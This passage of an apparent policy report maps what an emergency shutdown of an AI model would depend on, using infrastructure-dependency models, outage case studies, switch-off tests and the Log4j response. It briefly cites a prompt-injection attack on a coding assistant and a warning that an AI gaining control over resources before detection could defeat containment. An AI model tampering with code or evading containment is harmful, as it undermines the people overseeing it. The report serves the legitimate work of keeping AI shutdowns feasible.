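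Unlike all these disasters, an AI shutdown by software would also leave the infrastructure itself, the data centres, intact. *Estimating economic loss from cascading infrastructure failure* (Kelly, 2015) distinguishes damage to infrastructure from the production lost as a result. Storms destroy pylons and pumps, which people then have to rebuild. With no such damage to repair, recovery from an AI shutdown could be much faster than the hurricane figures suggest, once somebody decided it was safe to switch the models on again.

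### Three ways to represent AI

The worked example treated AI as a single sector. Analysts could also treat it as a layer inside every other sector, or as a common cause of failure among users of the same model.

| Representation | What the analyst estimates | Best suited to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sector | How much each sector loses without any AI | A shutdown of all AI | Lumps pump controllers together with chatbots |
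| Layer in each sector | The same, divided by where the AI runs | An order against hosted models | Doesn't show who shares a supplier |
| Common cause | How much each sector loses without each developer's models | An order against one developer | Needs records of suppliers from every sector |

If all AI stops, the layer produces the same result as the single sector. Power's direct loss of 0.1 and communications' direct loss of 0.2 go into c\* instead of A\*, and the rest of the calculation is unchanged. The layer is useful when only some AI stops. Suppose hosted models account for 0.02 of power's direct loss and 0.15 of communications', and local models account for the rest. If an order stopped only hosted models, power would lose 0.054 of its output and communications 0.172. With a single AI sector, an analyst would have to guess what fraction of "AI" the order had removed and apply that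 same fraction to both power and communications.

The common-cause version differs most from the single-sector model when one developer fails. If that developer supplies 30% of all AI, the single-sector model would put AI's inoperability at 0.3. Each sector's loss would then be 30% of its value in a full AI outage, or 0.046 for power and 0.078 for communications. But if all the phone companies rent from this developer and the power companies rent from others, communications would lose everything it gets from AI. Its total loss would be 0.217, nearly three times as much. Power would lose 0.043, entirely because it depends on communications.

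Treating AI as a single sector is therefore a poor way to model the orders that governments are most likely to give. The order of June 2026, for example, concerned two models from one company. To model such orders, an analyst would want to combine the layer and common-cause versions, with a column for each large developer and separate figures for models that run locally. Registers like those that European banks keep could supply the links to developers, and bills of materials could fill in some of the links that the registers missed.

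ARI comes closest to modelling AI as a single sector. It describes AI as a separate sector and traces its links with energy and communications, but in words, without coefficients. Most of these links are ways in which AI depends on those sectors, such as its reliance on the substations that feed data centres and the few exchange points that carry their traffic. ARI covers in much less detail how far power or communications would fail if AI did.

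### Whether to designate AI a critical infrastructure sector

ARI treats AI as a sector because it wants the US president to add AI to the 16 critical sectors. Designation would bring a lead agency, formal channels for sharing information with industry, and a duty to report serious cyber incidents. ARI bases its case on four criteria that CISA proposed for deciding what counts as a sector.

A sector should consist of assets, systems or networks that provide common functions. ARI's AI sector includes four groups: the companies that develop models, the data centres that run them, the makers of specialised chips, and the platforms that deliver AI to customers. These groups form a chain with a common product, but much of that chain already belongs to the information technology sector, which covers hardware, software and online services. ARI deals with this overlap by including whatever has AI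 as its primary purpose. This works for Anthropic but is harder to apply to a cloud company's data centre that runs AI models alongside ordinary websites.

The variety of things called AI is a bigger problem for mapping dependence. ARI's definition covers those who produce and deliver AI, so the water utility's forecasting model would remain part of the water sector. A complete list of the new sector's assets could therefore omit the model that schedules the pumps, even if it included every large data centre in the country.

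Disrupting the sector should have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, or public health or safety. To show this, ARI relies largely on evidence that AI is used. It cites a 2024 survey in which 64% of federal employees used AI applications at least several times a week, and a Treasury report that banks have relied on AI to detect fraud for over a decade. It also cites a claim by GitHub, a site for sharing code, that its assistant writes 46% of users' code on average. The federal employees were probably using tools like the utility's chatbot, and GitHub's figure is evidence of build-time dependence. Fraud detection is a better example, because payments might stop or become unsafe without it. ARI doesn't estimate how much output any sector would lose.

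Its stronger argument is that many systems run on a few general models, so a flaw in one could spread to everything built on it. The danger it describes is mainly tampering, and less an outage. In July 2025, for example, an attacker slipped malicious instructions into an Amazon coding assistant with 964,000 installations, and only a mistake in the instructions kept them from running. The inoperability model represents harm as lost output, so it cannot represent the harm from a system that gives wrong answers at full speed. Tampering may be a good reason to designate AI, but it doesn't show that switching AI off would be debilitating.

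For a sector to merit designation, existing rules and agencies should also be inadequate for managing its risks. ARI compares AI with space and the bioeconomy, which the White House did not add when it renewed the list of critical infrastructure sectors in 2024. A group of security experts had recommended designating space systems in 2023, and CISA had proposed considering both. ARI argues that space already had regulators and that the bioeconomy's risks resembled those of other sectors, whereas AI lacks an adequate regulator and has risks of its own, such as the theft of a model's weights.

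By ARI's own account, however, the officials gave a different reason for leaving out space. They said it was already so ingrained in "many different sectors" that designating it separately did not make sense. That objection applies at least as well to AI, which ARI describes as embedded throughout government and industry. A supporter could reply that every sector also uses electricity, yet nobody objects to an energy sector. That comparison works for hosted models, which, like electricity, come from identifiable companies through identifiable infrastructure, but it does not work for software built into a pump.

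The last criterion, that the sector would benefit from the coordination a designation brings, is the most convincing part of the case, at least for hosted models. A lead agency would have contacts at each large developer and cloud company, and could identify the firms whose failure would affect the most people. ARI also wants CISA and NIST, the federal standards institute, to classify AI systems by criteria that include the sector in which customers use them. If this classification involved asking the largest developers which products and infrastructure companies rely on their models, a few answers could fill many gaps in the map. ARI doesn't specifically propose asking them, and a designation alone would probably not compel companies to reply.

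### What the existing sectors have reported

The government could also ask the 16 existing sectors how much they depend on AI, and it has already tried something similar. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI gave the agencies responsible for each sector 90 days to assess the risks of using AI there, and told them to repeat the assessment every year. GAO reviewed the first assessments in December 2024. All of them identified uses of AI, but most did not fully identify the risks. None combined the size of the possible harm with its likelihood, so the agencies could not properly match their safeguards to the risks.

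GAO put much of the blame on the Department of Homeland Security's instructions, which had not asked for everything a full risk assessment requires. The agencies also had little time. The department issued a better template in August 2024 that closed some of the gaps, and it agreed to GAO's recommendation to close the rest. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the order that had required the yearly assessments.

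Even a complete set of these assessments would have left much of A\* blank, because the agencies mainly considered attacks and malfunctions, not how much a service could deliver without AI. Sellevåg's method suggests a shorter questionnaire. Each agency could ask a sample of operators how much of their service they would lose if hosted AI stopped for 12 hours, three days or a month, and then ask the same about all AI. The answers would be rough, and operators unaware of some of the models they rely on would underestimate their losses. The agency could also ask each operator to name the suppliers of the three systems it could least do without, which would at least show where to look for the models it had missed.

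## Tracing what an emergency shutdown would itself need

Questionnaires and sector models start from the many services that use AI. A planner can also start from the shutdown itself, list the steps it requires, and trace everything each step needs. This is the most direct way to find a shutdown-critical dependency of the blocking kind, such as a door that opens only while the model controlling it is running. It also takes far fewer records, because only a handful of companies and agencies would help to stop any one model.

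### The acts and their needs

| Act | What it needs | Where to look for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding | Reports of the incident; officials with the legal power to act | Software that sorts or summarises reports |
| Reaching the operators | Current contact details; a working phone network | Call routing, message filters |
| Proving authority | A way to check that the order is genuine | Identity checks, fraud detection |
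| Gaining access | Sign-in to control software, or entry to a building | Checks on logins, face recognition at doors |
| Cutting service | Control software; staff who know the procedure | Automated management of data centres |
| Keeping order and essential supply | Police, hospitals, water, power, payments | Forecasts, alarms, dispatch, fraud screening |

The planner asks the people who would carry out each act what they would pick up or log in to at three in the morning, and what that needs in order to work. An official might answer that she would phone the AI company's duty manager, whose number is in an online directory. Her call then depends on the directory, its sign-in system and the phone network, and the planner traces what each of those depends on in turn. The tracing stops at anything that works unaided, such as a printed phone list or a mechanical key.

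### Finding a loop

Suppose a government orders Northlake, the invented AI company, to stop its hosted model Orion 3. If an arrow means "needs", one branch of the drawing might be:

Orion 3 → control software → staff sign-in → login checker → Orion 3

Northlake needs the control software to stop or restart Orion 3. Staff have to sign in to that software, and a login checker examines each attempt for signs of fraud. The checker runs on Orion 3, so this branch of dependencies leads back to Orion 3.

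A computer can find such loops in a drawing of any size. It follows the arrows from the starting point and records its path. If an arrow leads back to something on that path, there is a circular dependence. The computer doesn't need to retrace anything it has already traced on another branch.

Northlake's loop causes no trouble on an ordinary day, and staff could sign in and begin a shutdown while Orion 3 was still running. But if they stopped its copies one data centre at a time, the checker might lose access to its model halfway through and lock them out while other copies kept running. They also couldn't sign in afterwards to restart Orion 3. If the emergency is that Orion 3 is misbehaving, nobody should rely on it to decide who may sign in.

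Meta, which owns Facebook, ran into the halfway problem while preparing its data centres for sudden power cuts. According to Meta's *Lights Out, Systems On* (2026), the shutdown signals sent to services also shut down the software that coordinates shutdowns, so some services never received a signal and kept running. Meta solved this by letting the coordinating software ignore shutdown signals about power. Northlake could not exempt its login checker in the same way, because the checker runs on the model that the government wants to stop.

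A loop in the drawing may be harmless. To find out, the planner works forwards, first marking everything that works unaided and without the AI in question. The planner then marks anything whose needs are all marked, and repeats this step until nothing more can be marked. If either of two things would meet a need, only one of them has to be marked. The shutdown can go ahead only if every act it requires is marked by the end.

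At Northlake, the login checker never gets a mark, so staff sign-in and the control software don't get one either. If the company keeps a sealed emergency password that bypasses the checker, sign-in gets a mark and then so does the control software, and staff can stop every copy. The loop is still in the drawing, but it no longer blocks anything, as long as someone has tested the password.

### Restarting a power grid

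Grid operators have to find loops in advance because they may need to restart the grid after a total blackout. Most large power plants need electricity to start, as the US energy regulator FERC explains. Restart plans therefore rely on "blackstart" plants, which can start without power from the grid.

Many of these plants burn natural gas. EUCI's *Coordination of Texas electric and natural gas sectors key* quotes a 2023 study by FERC and the industry's reliability bodies, which found that gas companies mostly cannot produce, process or transport gas without electricity. In Texas, most of the plants that would start first run mainly on gas, so a restart there could depend on gas that cannot be supplied until power is available.

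Stored fuel can break this loop if it lasts long enough. Suppose a blackstart plant has fuel for 12 hours, and crews need eight hours to get power to the compressor that pushes gas down its pipeline. If gas flows as soon as the compressor has power, it arrives four hours before the stored fuel runs out. But if a storm brings down lines and the crews need 15 hours, the plant stops three hours too early. The drawing of dependencies is the same in both cases, so a planner also needs to record how long each stock lasts and how long the step it covers would take. The 2023 study, which Utility Dive also quotes, found that stored gas might help plants get fuel more quickly and reliably after a blackout.

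NERC's *Blackstart Resource Availability and Readiness in the Eastern and Western Interconnections* (2025) extends the work to the rest of the mainland grid. NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids, recommends that grid companies trace the gas supply route to each blackstart plant, including the source of the gas, and look for single points of failure. It also recommends that plant owners check how they would contact fuel suppliers during a blackout. Some restart plans rely on a temporary waiver of pollution rules, which would not appear on a map of pipes and wires. NERC wants companies to make sure they could request the waiver without power.

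Finding the loops does not guarantee that the plants meant to break them will run. More than 150 units designated for blackstart, with a combined capacity of about 19,000 megawatts, had outages during Winter Storm Elliott in December 2022. Of these, 119 ran on gas. The eastern grid avoided a total blackout, so nobody needed them for a restart, but the same cold that might have caused a blackout was also disabling the plants meant to restore power.

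### Repair tools that needed the broken network

Facebook discovered some of its loops during an emergency. On 4 October 2021, a maintenance command meant to check the capacity of the network between its data centres disconnected all of them, according to Facebook (2021). A tool that should have blocked the command had a bug. The servers that tell the rest of the internet where to find Facebook then took themselves offline, as they were designed to do when they lost contact with the data centres.

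Engineers could not reach the data centres remotely because both the normal connection and the separate emergency one were down. Many of their tools for investigating the outage had also stopped working because they relied on the address servers. Facebook sent engineers to the sites, where strict security slowed them down. Fox Business' *Facebook employees' badges not allowing them in buildings amid outage*, citing the New York Times, reported that some employees' badges had stopped working and that security engineers could not get into server areas. Facebook's own account mentions the time it took to activate secure access procedures, but not the badges.

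*How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously* (Richard, 2022) puts Facebook's outage at about six hours. It would have lasted longer if people had not been able to travel to the machines and work on them by hand, which was slow. Services also had to be restored carefully, because power use at individual data centres had fallen by tens of megawatts and a sudden return could have damaged electrical systems. Facebook had practised large restarts, but never the loss of its whole network. It concluded that tight security was worth a slower recovery from a rare accident. An AI company trying to stop a dangerous model might not be able to wait that long.

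On 8 July 2022, engineers at the Canadian telecoms company Rogers deleted a filter while upgrading the network, and a flood of routing data crashed the core routers. More than 12 million customers lost service, and the outage lasted about 26 hours. Rogers could not call its own staff either. Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), an independent review, found that the network Rogers used to manage its equipment ran over the same core. Staff working remotely could not reach the routers, so technicians had to go to them in person.

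Most of the staff also used Rogers for their own phones and internet, so managers struggled to assemble the emergency team. Almost five hours after the outage began, Rogers sent SIM cards from rival networks to its remote sites so that people there could talk to one another. Without the routers' error logs, engineers took about 14 hours to identify the cause. Rogers has since built a separate management network and given its emergency teams backup phone service from other companies. In a July 2026 letter on the CRTC's *General Information* page, Rogers told the Canadian regulator that it had carried out every measure the reviewers recommended.

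Tracing backward from "repair the network" would probably have exposed most of this within a few questions. At Rogers, asking how the repair team would phone each other might have been enough. Both companies had access to all the facts because the loops were largely inside their own operations. A trace for an AI shutdown would have to cover a government, a phone company, an AI developer and perhaps several cloud companies, none of which can see the whole chain.

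### AI in a login chain

Neither outage involved AI in a documented way, but the Cloudflare outage of November 2025 did. An oversized input file for Cloudflare's bot-detection model crashed its routing software. Some customers then could not log in to change their settings because the login page used Turnstile, Cloudflare's tool for checking that a visitor is human, which had also failed. Cloudflare reports that customers who were not already logged in had trouble from 11:30 to 13:10 and again from 14:40 to 15:30, when a backlog of login attempts overwhelmed the system after the main repair. According to Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), the company's security systems also kept its own engineers from tools they needed for the repair.

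Logging in depended on the bot-detection model because of how the routing software handled a file it couldn't read. A planner might reasonably have missed this, because nobody needs a bot score to change a setting. Cloudflare has since changed that software to use the last good file, or to let traffic through if there isn't one. Tracing a chain therefore means asking what each component does when the next one fails, as well as what it normally uses.

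Cloudflare then did something close to a backward trace. Its May 2026 follow-up to *Code Orange* describes an audit of the tools engineers need to see what is wrong, find the cause and make changes. The company created backup ways to authorise access to 18 key services and rehearsed them with more than 200 staff on 7 April. It also introduced AI reviewers that check all its code against internal rules and require extra human review where they find a possible breach. A planner would want to know whether an urgent repair could go out while those reviewers were switched off.

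### The odds of knowing a whole chain

Engineers miss some dependencies because they appear only under particular conditions. GitHub, the code-sharing site, keeps its own source code on GitHub, so it maintains a separate copy in case the site goes down. That dependency is easy to see, but others are harder to spot. For example, a repair tool already on the machine might check GitHub for updates whenever it starts, and may hang if it gets no answer. Or a repair script may call another internal service that tries to download something from GitHub. Each team used to review its own scripts for such dependencies, but teams found many of them only during an incident.

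GitHub now finds circular dependencies by blocking connections. The machine that runs a repair script also serves customers, so GitHub restricts only the script and logs any blocked address it tries to look up. A similar method could test whether a shutdown script calls an AI service, but not whether steps such as making a phone call or opening a door depend on one. Meta (2022) also found that it could not determine from theory and design documents alone whether circular dependencies would prevent a recovery.

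Small error rates compound along a chain, as they do in a search through bills of materials. If planners have a 90% chance of recording each link correctly, independently of the others, they would get a whole five-link chain right only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). If each of the six acts has its own five-link chain, the chance of getting all 30 links right is about 4%. For a 90% chance of getting a single five-link chain right, they would have to record each link correctly about 98% of the time. In practice, mistakes tend to cluster, for example because one supplier refuses to answer questions. Clustering makes a complete chain more likely than calculated here, but it also leaves larger gaps in the incomplete ones.

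Most missing links would do no harm, since many involve no AI or have a fallback. Suppose that one link in ten relies on the AI and has no fallback, whether or not anyone has recorded it. Each link then has a 1% chance of being both missing and a blockage, and the chance of at least one hidden blockage among the 30 is 26%. A second team that independently found 90% of the links the first team missed would reduce this to 3%. Checking 30 links twice takes little time, while few governments could afford to survey every water utility twice.

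### Whether the smaller map is enough

The best argument for the smaller map is that somebody could finish it. The software company Atlassian analysed dependencies across a platform of thousands of services, and found and removed hundreds of critical risks. The first five acts of a shutdown would probably involve fewer components than Atlassian's platform, though they belong to many more organisations. In a loss-of-control emergency, being unable to stop the model could also be the worst outcome, so it makes sense to look first for anything that could block a shutdown.

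However, this map shows what would block a shutdown and can miss much of the harm the shutdown would cause. In the Rogers outage, for example, tracing what engineers needed to repair the network would have led to the management network and the staff phones. It would not have led to Interac, a Canadian payment service that relied on Rogers, because no engineer needs Interac to repair a router. Similarly, nobody needs the water utility's leak and intrusion alarm to stop Orion 3, so the alarm would not appear in the first five chains, even if a thousand utilities were about to lose the same alarm.

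The sixth act, keeping order and essential supply, is supposed to cover these harms. But tracing everything it needs would mean surveying every waterworks, hospital and bank in the country, which the planner wanted to avoid. NERC faces the same problem and recommends that restart plans distinguish electricity customers that are critical in themselves from those that the restart needs, such as gas processing plants. A gas plant might rank low on a list of critical customers but near the top of a list of those the restart needs. Planners for an AI shutdown would also need both lists, and backward tracing is good at producing only the second.

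They could keep the first list short by setting a time limit. If a government expects to keep a model off for three days, it can ask large operators only about services where losing the model would start to cause harm within that time. The list would then include the utility's alarm but not its chatbot. The answers would still depend on operators knowing which products contain the model, so this part of the map would be less reliable than the rest.

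No published government or research exercise from 2025 or 2026 is known to have traced such chains for AI, though governments might well keep one secret. Somani and colleagues recommend that AI developers set up escalation procedures and test them in regular exercises. Those exercises would be a good opportunity to try a trace. They also warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone notices. In that case, a trace done in advance could be wrong about who controls what.

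The mapping project at the Institute for Security and Technology concerns cyberattacks that use AI, not switching AI off. But its volunteers may advise small operators to hold a "Day Without Internet", a drill in which staff run the service by hand. During the drill, a utility would lose access to its hosted models and everything else online, and would find out whether its staff could manage without them.

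## Switch-off tests and outages as evidence of dependence

Removing a service, on purpose or by accident, shows what happens without the AI and how soon, which are the last two questions in a dependency record. It also shows whether the fallback works. A utility that holds a "Day Without Internet", for example, may discover problems that no register or scan would have shown, such as a printed phone list that is three years old or level switches that only one engineer remembers how to set.

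### Three kinds of planned test

The safest switch-off test is to cut off the AI in a test copy of the software, where a failure harms nobody. But a test copy has no real customers or night shift, and it may lack the small scripts that staff have added to the live system.

Large internet companies deliberately cause failures in their live systems, a practice called chaos engineering. In the early 2010s Netflix built Chaos Monkey, a program that shuts down randomly chosen servers during working hours, when engineers are there to respond. In a typical experiment, engineers choose a measure of normal service, disable one component for a small share of users, and restore it immediately if the measure drops.

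Hospitals can't experiment as freely, so they hold downtime drills in which nurses switch to paper forms and runners carry test results between departments. Operators at the invented water utility similarly rehearse using the level switches every spring. Drills test people as well as software, but managers tend to announce them in advance and put extra staff on duty, which can make a fallback look better than it would be in an unexpected outage at night.

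### A protocol for removing one AI service

Merritt Baer of Enkrypt AI described a "kill test" to VentureBeat. An organisation picks its most critical AI supplier, disables the access key in a test copy of its systems, and spends 48 hours recording what breaks, what gets worse without triggering an alert, and which errors its emergency plans don't cover. This is one security chief's advice and not an established standard, but it is a useful starting point.

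An organisation can run a switch-off test by itself only if it controls the calls to the model. If the utility used PipeWatch, it could block the calls to Northlake, but its existing alarm's calls come from the monitoring firm's computers. Blocking the firm altogether would also cut off the firm's staff and software, so the utility would have to ask the firm to switch off only the model.

A 48-hour test doesn't suit every system either. In a heatwave, the utility's reservoirs would run dry just as the test ended, while the backlog of letters caused by losing the chatbot would take weeks to build up. The following table adapts the test to the utility's three systems.

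| | Staff chatbot | Demand forecast | Leak and intrusion alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | One department loses access | A test copy loses the model, and then the level switches too | The duty engineer stops receiving alerts |
| Safeguard | Access returns in an emergency | No connection to the real pumps | A supervisor still sees the alerts and can step in |
| Duration | Four weeks | Five simulated days of a recorded heatwave | Ten night shifts |
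| What to measure | Backlog of letters | Reservoir level, hour by hour | How many simulated faults the engineer notices, and how quickly |
| Silent degradation | More mistakes in letters | Higher electricity costs | Faults that nobody notices |

Silent degradation is a loss of quality that triggers no error message. Testers can detect it only if they measured quality before the test. To measure the alarm's quality, they could insert 20 simulated faults into the pressure readings. If the alarm catches 18 and the engineer working without it catches 7, the utility knows that its fallback is poor, even though the water kept flowing.

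### What accidental outages exposed

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed Windows computers, 8.5 million of them by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but its customers had to repair many of the machines by hand, and some took days to recover. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, hospitals postponed operations, and some American emergency call centres lost their dispatch systems. An airline listing the systems its flights depend on might well have left out its antivirus software.

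The Amazon Web Services outage of 20 October 2025 began when two automated processes interfered with each other and left an empty entry in the address records of a database service in Virginia. Programs could no longer find the database, and full recovery took about 15 hours. The outage disrupted British banks, the UK tax authority's website, and internet-connected mattresses, whose owners couldn't adjust the temperature. The AI search service Perplexity also went down.

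AI services often fail because another company's service fails. The Cloudflare outage of November 2025, for example, also disrupted ChatGPT. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, collected reports of outages at 17 AI developers from January 2025 to October 2026 and found 709 that lasted between one and 24 hours and affected programmers or the software calling the models. These lasted under four hours on average. Where the developer gave a cause, 27% were due to a cloud provider, 20% to a change in software or settings, and 19% to too much demand. But 95% of the developers' status reports gave no cause, so these percentages may not represent all outages.

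Some outages have causes that have little to do with technology and that a planner tracing cables and servers would probably miss. On 17 July 2026, Claude Fable 5 was unavailable for 1 hour and 11 minutes, according to Pingoru's *Elevated errors across Fable 5* (2026). An automatically generated summary in IsDown's *Elevated errors across Fable 5* (2026) attributes this to a billing error that wrongly required customers to have usage credits.

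### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In the summer of 2026, a government order made Fable 5 unavailable for 19 days. Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to its statement, quoted by Willison (2026), it received the order to bar foreign nationals from both models three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Washington time. Anthropic had 90 minutes to take Fable 5 down, according to an Axios headline that Perez cites. That would have left customers no time to start looking for the products and scripts that used it.

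While Fable 5 was suspended, customers could still use Anthropic's other models. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, tracked the pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code) of 297 programmers who had used Fable 5 and compared them with those of 8,908 who used the older Opus 4.8. During the suspension, 74.6% of the Fable 5 users' pull requests named Opus 4.8. These users opened 4.8 pull requests a day before Fable 5 came out and 5.0 a day while it was suspended. The share accepted within a week was 1.4 percentage points higher when they had Fable 5, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

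These programmers barely depended on Fable 5, judging by the removal test. The result is little evidence of how much they depended on AI, since most switched to another model from the same company. Their access to Fable 5 had also lasted only three days, too little time to build much on it. Acceptance is also a weak measure of quality, because programmers approved their own changes in 95% of the sampled cases.

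Fable 5 was slightly different when it came back on 1 July. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that a new safety filter blocked harmless requests more often during routine programming, and that Opus 4.8 would answer the blocked requests instead. Customers who reached Fable 5 through Amazon, Google or Microsoft waited longer for it to return. A switch-off test should therefore continue after the service returns, to check that everything works with the restored version.

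### Italy's ChatGPT ban

An outage or ban can serve as a natural experiment when it takes AI away from some people but not others. Researchers compare how the two groups change. If programmers' output fell by 5% in Italy after a ban there and rose by 2% in France, they would estimate that the ban reduced output by about 7 percentage points.

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT at the start of April 2023 over privacy concerns, and access returned about four weeks later. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) reported that the output of Italian users of the code-sharing site GitHub fell by around 50% in the first two business days. Kreitmeir and Raschky, who wrote the paper, no longer stand by that figure. Their later paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), replaced it with an analysis of more than 36,000 GitHub users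 in Italy, Austria, France and Spain. It compared four working days before the ban with four after it and found no significant overall change in output. Italian users became less likely to resolve reported problems on a given day, by about a third of the average rate. Less experienced users became slightly more productive, perhaps because they had been losing time to ChatGPT's mistakes.

A longer study, *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025), found that productivity fell by 6.4% without ChatGPT, and the use of new programming languages by 8.4%. It followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal for eight weeks before the four-week ban, during it, and for four weeks afterwards. The longer period is a plausible explanation for the difference between the two studies, because software projects take weeks and a delay in one stage may show up only in the next. It may not be the full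 explanation, because the studies also used different comparison countries and measures.

Both results probably understate the dependence of people who actually lost access to ChatGPT. Claude, Google's Bard and the coding assistant GitHub Copilot remained available, and Kreitmeir and Raschky found a sudden rise in signs that Italians were using location-hiding tools to get around the ban. Bonabi and colleagues tested for such workarounds and concluded that they hardly affected the estimates. ChatGPT was also only four months old at the time of the ban, and people have since had years to build their work around it.

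Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues found in *The impact of generative AI on information processing* that financial analysts in Italy issued fewer earnings forecasts during the ban than foreign analysts covering the same companies.

### Trading during AI outages

Short outages also affect how much people trade. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, studied eight major ChatGPT outages between February and August 2023. During the outages, trading volume on the New York Stock Exchange was roughly 6% below average, according to SMU, the Singapore university where the study originated. Xiaoxue He, in *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding*, later found a similar fall of 5.6% in trading by private investors. The exchange, which is the critical function here, kept working while some of its users traded less.

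Wu's study separates build-time from run-time dependence using Ethereum, a public blockchain that records both when someone publishes an automated trading program and when the program trades. On the day of an eight-hour outage at Anthropic or OpenAI, the number of accounts publishing new trading programs fell to 67% of its usual level. Programs already running kept trading, and one common type of trade continued at 99% of its usual rate during outages. AI had evidently helped to write these programs but was not needed to run them. However, forced sales of the assets behind risky loans fell by half or more during outages, and Wu could not establish why.

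A regulator could use this method to look for hidden run-time dependence without asking anyone which AI they use. For example, it could compare ambulance dispatch times during the 709 outages with dispatch times at the same hours in other weeks. If dispatch slowed whenever one developer's models were down, something in the dispatch chain would probably be using them. The regulator would first have to exclude cloud failures that affected both the AI and the dispatch software. The method would also miss systems that can run for a day without their model, such as the utility's forecast.

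### Why short tests understate dependence

People can hide the effects of losing AI for a few days by lowering their standards and putting work off. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked ten frequent users in South Korea to work without language models for four days and keep a diary. One stopped polishing her English emails to her professor and left other tasks until the study was over. Another adjusted her schedule or worked overtime. A manager counting finished work might have noticed little by the fourth day, but the postponed tasks would have piled up over a month.

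The timing of a test also matters. One participant said she would not have joined the study if she'd had a coding assignment that week. Organisations are also likely to test in a quiet period, when they need the AI least.

Skills decline too slowly for a switch-off test to measure. In a study that Wu cites, customer-support staff kept their faster pace when their AI assistant failed, apparently because they had learned from it. But all ten participants in Oh and colleagues' study felt that using language models had held back their skills. Both could be true, since experienced workers may learn from an assistant while beginners may never learn to manage without one. The utility may pass this spring's rehearsal with level switches because its operators ran the pumps that way for years before they had the forecast. It could fail the same rehearsal in ten years, after those operators have retired,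 so the record of a test needs a date.

An outage at one AI supplier also doesn't show what would happen if all of them failed. Suppose AI companies together handle 100 requests a second, and each could handle 20% more than it does now. If a company handling 10 of these requests stops, the others can absorb up to 18, so customers who switch lose nothing. A planner who had seen only this outage would conclude that nobody depends on AI. But if a company handling 40 stops, the others can absorb only 12, and 28 requests a second go unanswered. If all the companies stop, all 100 go unanswered.

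Simultaneous outages would be better evidence, and some must already have happened. Wu's registry lists about 838 hours of disruption at Anthropic and 887 at OpenAI over 22 months. If these were unrelated, they would have overlapped by chance for about 46 hours. Many of the disruptions were only partial, but researchers could compare the overlapping hours with hours when only one company had a disruption.

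An organisation can also block every hosted model at once during a drill. But its suppliers and neighbours would still have their models, and could offer help that they couldn't spare in a general shutdown.

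## Two earlier searches for hidden software: Log4Shell and the year 2000 problem

A drill covers one organisation at a time, but the US government has twice had to look for hidden software across all its departments while urging the rest of the country to do the same. In the late 1990s it looked for programs that would misread dates after 1999, and in December 2021 it looked for a small component called Log4j. Both efforts give an idea of how much such searches find, how long they take and what they miss, though neither concerned AI.

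### What Log4j does and why it was hard to find

Log4j is a free software library that programmers build into Java programs to keep a log, a record of events such as logins and errors. Volunteers maintain it under the Apache Software Foundation, a non-profit. In 2013 they accepted a feature that let Log4j look up information on other computers while it wrote an entry. In 2021 an engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba reported that attackers could abuse this feature without a password. If they sent a program specially written text and Log4j recorded it, Log4j could fetch the attackers' code and run it. The flaw became known as Log4Shell, and US government analysts gave it the highest possible severity score.

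Many organisations had Log4j without having chosen it. A hospital might buy a billing program built with a reporting tool that itself used Log4j. Java programs usually come as archive files, which can contain further archives, and the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022) found that common scanning methods had difficulty with copies buried in this way. Almost 7,000 open source projects relied on Log4j by mid-December 2021, and Apache had no list of users because anyone could download the software.

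Searchers also had to check programs that weren't directly reachable from the internet. A website written in another language could pass the attackers' text to a Java program behind it, which might then record the text with Log4j.

### The response in December 2021

An Alibaba engineer reported the flaw to Apache on 24 November. Apache's volunteers prepared a fix in public view, as open source projects usually do, and on 9 December a Chinese security company posted about the flaw. Apache released the fix the next day. Within five days of the disclosure, Cloudflare was seeing 400 attempted attacks per second. Researchers then found more flaws, and Apache issued three further upgrades by 28 December, so organisations that had patched promptly had to patch again.

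CISA opened a public list of affected products on 13 December, with help from the Dutch cyber security agency and an independent researcher. A vendor could use it to tell all its customers at once whether its products were affected. CISA at first gave federal agencies until Christmas Eve to deal with the flaw but, Federal News Network reported, said little about what they had to do.

On 17 December, CISA issued more detailed orders in *Emergency Directive 22-02 Mitigate Apache Log4j Vulnerability* (2021). Civilian agencies had six days to list every system that accepted data from the internet, including the databases and other software behind it, and check each program against the public list. If a product was missing, they had to ask CISA to add it. They then had to update each affected program, protect it temporarily or remove it from the network. By 28 December they had to report the vendor,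 name and version of each affected program and what they had done about it.

CISA and others also wrote scanning tools within days. But CISA told agencies not to rely on scans alone, and to compare their installed software with the list, analyse code and search by hand. Finding vulnerable software didn't always lead to a repair, because a customer usually had to wait for the vendor to add Apache's fix to its product. CISA closed the directive in April 2022 and moved the remaining work to its standing rules.

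### What the Review Board found

The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry experts, published its findings in July 2022 after consulting nearly 80 organisations and individuals. The organisations that responded best already knew where they used Log4j, but few organisations did. One cabinet department spent 33,000 hours, about a year's work for 17 people, protecting its own networks from the flaw in this single library. This delayed other work.

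The Board spoke with groups representing organisations that already used bills of materials, which should have made the search easier, but none reported having found vulnerable copies of Log4j that way. The lists often lacked version numbers, and vendors filled in the fields differently, which made automatic searches difficult. Today's standards call for a version and a standard identifier, so the experience of 2021 is weaker evidence about lists that follow them.

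Attackers exploited the flaw less than many experts had predicted, and the Board knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure. It was cautious about this conclusion because many organisations kept no record of such attacks and reporting was mostly voluntary. The Board's evidence is not enough to tell whether the rush to patch prevented attacks or the danger was smaller than it looked.

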